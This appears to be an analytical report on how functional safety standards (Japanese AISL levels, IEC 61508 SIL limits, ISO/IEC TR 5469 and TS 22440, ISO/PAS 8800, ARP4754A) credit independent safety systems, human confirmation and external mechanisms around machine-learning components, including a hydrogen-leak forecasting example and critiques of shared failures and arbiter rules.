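An independent safety system can lower the model's required level much more than an external safety mechanism can. If the reactor overheated without protection, it could kill someone, which is severity I. At that severity, the table requires a SIL assessment even if the model only informs an operator. But if the owner can show by functional safety methods that the interlock prevents all injuries and direct damage, the model's level is AISL 0. The guidelines then add no special requirements, though ordinary quality control still applies. The owner may choose a higher level if a shutdown would still cause a large loss of production.

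The table assigns all dangerous situations the same high likelihood, which is cautious for a model that has to meet a safety level. But at AISL 0, the guidelines don't limit how often the model drives the reactor to its trip point, so the owner needs a separate limit.

### The limit at SIL 1

The Council prohibits assigning a safety function of SIL 2 or higher to an ML component. If an assessment assigns such a function to one, the designers have to change the system, for example by adding an independent safety system or more human involvement. The Council based the ban on the state of international discussions in March 2021 and intended to update it in later revisions.

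The ban limits only the model's share of the protection. Suppose the reactor's protection may fail on at most 0.05% of demands, which is within the SIL 3 band. If the interlock fails on 1% of demands, a separate learned shutdown function may fail on up to 5%, which is within the SIL 1 band. This division is valid only if the two fail independently. If their failures had a correlation of 0.1, they would fail together on about 0.27% of demands, more than five times the limit.

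A model that reaches AISL 1 doesn't automatically qualify for SIL 1. It must also conform to IEC 61508, whose software requirements assume conventional development from a specification.

### The international technical report

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC addressed this mismatch in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which engineers usually call TR 5469. It points out that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

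TR 5469 classifies an application by *usage level* and *technology class*. The usage level reflects how much influence the AI has on safety. The six levels range from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions within a safety function, to D, where the AI is outside the safety function and separate enough not to affect it. The technology class reflects how far engineers can develop and review the AI with existing methods. They can do so fully in class I, only partly in class II, and not at all in class III.

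A level D system is the easiest to justify because engineers can apply existing risk-reduction methods to the conventional safety function. Like the Japanese procedure, this approach gives most credit to protection from outside the model. But ISO/IEC describe the risk for each combination of level and class only qualitatively, so designers can't use these descriptions to work out how many more errors they may accept from a model after adding a safeguard.

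The report also covers three arrangements from the earlier designs, which can be combined: switching to a backup without AI, supervision with constraints, and redundant ML components with a voter. To make shared failures less likely among redundant components, the draft that Egawa and Mariani presented suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors, hardware and AI methods, or formulating the problem differently for each component. This advice is useful, but the draft doesn't quantify how much any of these differences helps. Combining the networks that Doran and Reif trained on separate halves of the data, for example, helped very little.

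### A hydrogen leak at level D

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) applies this classification to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. An emergency shutdown triggers automatically when the hydrogen concentration reaches about 4% in air, the level at which the gas can burn. Before that point, the paper's AI system estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early and avoid a costly shutdown.

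The AI system is assigned to level D because conventional logic controls the shutdown. It still has safeguards. An input guard checks incoming data, a monitor watches for unfamiliar inputs and unusual internal behaviour, and an operator can override the output. A fault in these safeguards may cause unnecessary action but can't prevent the emergency shutdown.

The forecast's average error in hydrogen concentration is about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. If these figures are fractions of the gas volume, the average error is 1.8 percentage points, almost half of the 4% limit. That may be good enough for an early warning, but it would be a poor basis for the shutdown itself. The test data also came from an experimental channel, not a ship.

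The forecast and the shutdown use the same hydrogen sensors. Level D is still justified because the AI can't interfere with the shutdown. But a sensor that reads too low could delay the shutdown and make the forecast falsely reassuring, so an assessor who counts the forecast as an additional layer of protection would have to check the sensors separately.

### The successor to TR 5469

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for processes, methods and architectures. They apply both to AI inside a safety function and to conventional safety functions that protect a system with AI. Engineers are to use them together with the functional safety standards for their field.

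Part 2 of TS 22440 will contain guidance and Part 3 will contain examples, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. BSI also reports that a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as under development, so designers couldn't yet treat its requirements as settled.

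People disagree about how strict requirements should be below SIL 1. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post from October 2025, acknowledges the view that functions below this level shouldn't be regulated too strongly. It still favours asking for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid evidence that the concept works, because some people are satisfied once a trained system has behaved well.

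The Liaison Council divided the region below SIL 1 into AISL 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for a similar reason. Conventional software without a SIL still goes through established quality controls, but machine learning had no equally established ones. Light regulation at this level is therefore easier to defend for an alarm limit than for a trained model.

### Cars and aircraft

Carmakers use several safety standards together. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has failed. A camera model that misses a pedestrian in fog can be working as designed, so it needs analysis under ISO 21448.

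ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the safety of AI systems in road vehicles. Engineers break down the vehicle's safety requirements and allocate some of them to the AI system. If the AI system can't meet them, the engineers may have to revise the safety concept of the surrounding system as well. A rule-based safeguard can therefore be credited with the part of a requirement it takes over, and the size of that part depends on the design.

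*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor called FAME can serve as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262 because it detects the AI's silent failures and triggers a safe state. On this view, engineers can certify a complex model for the most safety-critical functions by relying on the monitor.

The argument is reasonable if the monitor detects enough of the dangerous failures. But an unchanged monitor can detect a smaller share of those failures after developers train the model further, as happened in simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, so certifying the monitor alone would not be enough.

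The requirements for AI in cars may soon change. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals from February for two new parts of ISO/PAS 8800, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements. Both proposals were at the first stage of the process.

In aviation, a backup can justify a larger reduction in development rigour, but only if engineers can show that it is sufficiently independent of the main part. ARP4754A, an industry recommended practice, then lets them split a function that needs level A, the strictest level, into a main part and a backup, with one built to level A and the other to level C. Engineers traditionally build the main part to level A. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing this for machine learning, with the learned main part at level C and the backup at level A.

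This is a proposal by engineers, not a regulator's ruling, and it depends on how often the backup has to take over. A backup meant only to get the aircraft home may be acceptable if the learned part fails on one flight in 10,000, but perhaps not if it fails on one in five, because the backup would then do much of the ordinary flying.

### Do the fixed credits match the real protection?

The decimals in AISL 0.1 and 0.2 only rank the levels. A model at 0.1 doesn't necessarily make half as many dangerous errors as one at 0.2, so the one-step reduction for an external safety mechanism doesn't correspond to any particular reduction in risk. The step is also the same size for every mechanism that meets the conditions.

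Two mechanisms can meet these conditions and still differ greatly in value. Suppose a model proposes 100 dangerous feed rates a year, and a limiter blocks every rate above 40 litres a minute. If 90 of the dangerous rates are above 40, the limiter leaves 10. If the cooling line is often partly clogged, most of the dangerous rates may be below 40, and the limiter might leave 90. The limiter's hardware and software could be equally dependable in both cases. Basing its design on a SIL assessment helps ensure it works when needed, but the credit should also depend on the share of the model's dangerous errors it can detect.

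The credit for human involvement has the same weakness. At severity III, an operator's confirmation is enough to replace the full SIL assessment, whether the operator looks after one machine or a hundred. The table does not account for the late answers that a heavy workload caused in the earlier queueing example.

Which outputs the person checks also matters. For early fault detection, the AISL concerns missed detections, but in the Council's own example the operator checks the plant after an alert. These checks reduce the harm from false alarms but can't catch a fault that triggered no alert. For the checks to earn credit against missed detections, the operator would also have to check situations that the model classifies as normal, as the definition of human confirmation implies.

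### Do they allow for shared failures?

The credits can also add up. At severity III, a model that only informs a person has AISL 0.1, and an external safety mechanism lowers this to AISL 0. If the operator and the mechanism both depend on the same temperature probe, one fault defeats both. The conditions for the one-step reduction don't require separate sensors and mention independence only for software, although the Council's diagram shows separate inputs for the model, the external mechanism and the independent safety system.

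A stricter approach is to set a minimum for the claimed probability of failure, as Littlewood and Rushby do with their extra term for shared problems. The minimum is a judgement, like the AISL step, but it prevents designers from claiming an arbitrarily low probability by multiplying small ones together. The AISL table has no such term because it doesn't calculate a combined probability.

### Does anyone have to assess the arbiter?

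If a plant needs a SIL assessment, the Council requires the assessment to cover all the safety-related systems together, which should include any arbiter that forms part of a safety function. An assessor using the simple table considers the harm, the human involvement and the external mechanism, but doesn't have to calculate how the joining rule affects the whole system's errors.

As a result, a mechanism that makes the system miss more faults could lower the model's AISL. Suppose an arbiter suppresses the model's alarm unless an alarm limit confirms it. In the example with 100,000 assessments, this rule raises the number of missed faults from 5 to 24. Yet the arbiter stops an output that is inconsistent with another system's output, which is one of the Council's examples of what an external safety mechanism does. If engineers also base its design on a SIL assessment and keep it running constantly,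 it seems to meet the conditions for lowering the model's AISL.

A careful assessor could refuse the credit, because the Council also says that an external mechanism must improve safety. But nothing in the simple procedure would make the assessor notice the problem. To show that a model is reliable, the Council requires evidence that other components and people suitably limit the demands the plant places on it. It then accepts that setting the levels according to the procedure accounts for this, so the assessor doesn't need to test the combination separately.

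Existing software standards only partly fill this gap, because they cover the arbiter's code but not the choice of joining rule. A requirement on that choice would fit naturally in Part 1 of TS 22440, whose scope includes architectures that join AI to conventional safety functions. An assessor could then ask how often the whole system misses faults and raises false alarms under the chosen rule, with the model and the rule tested on the same cases.
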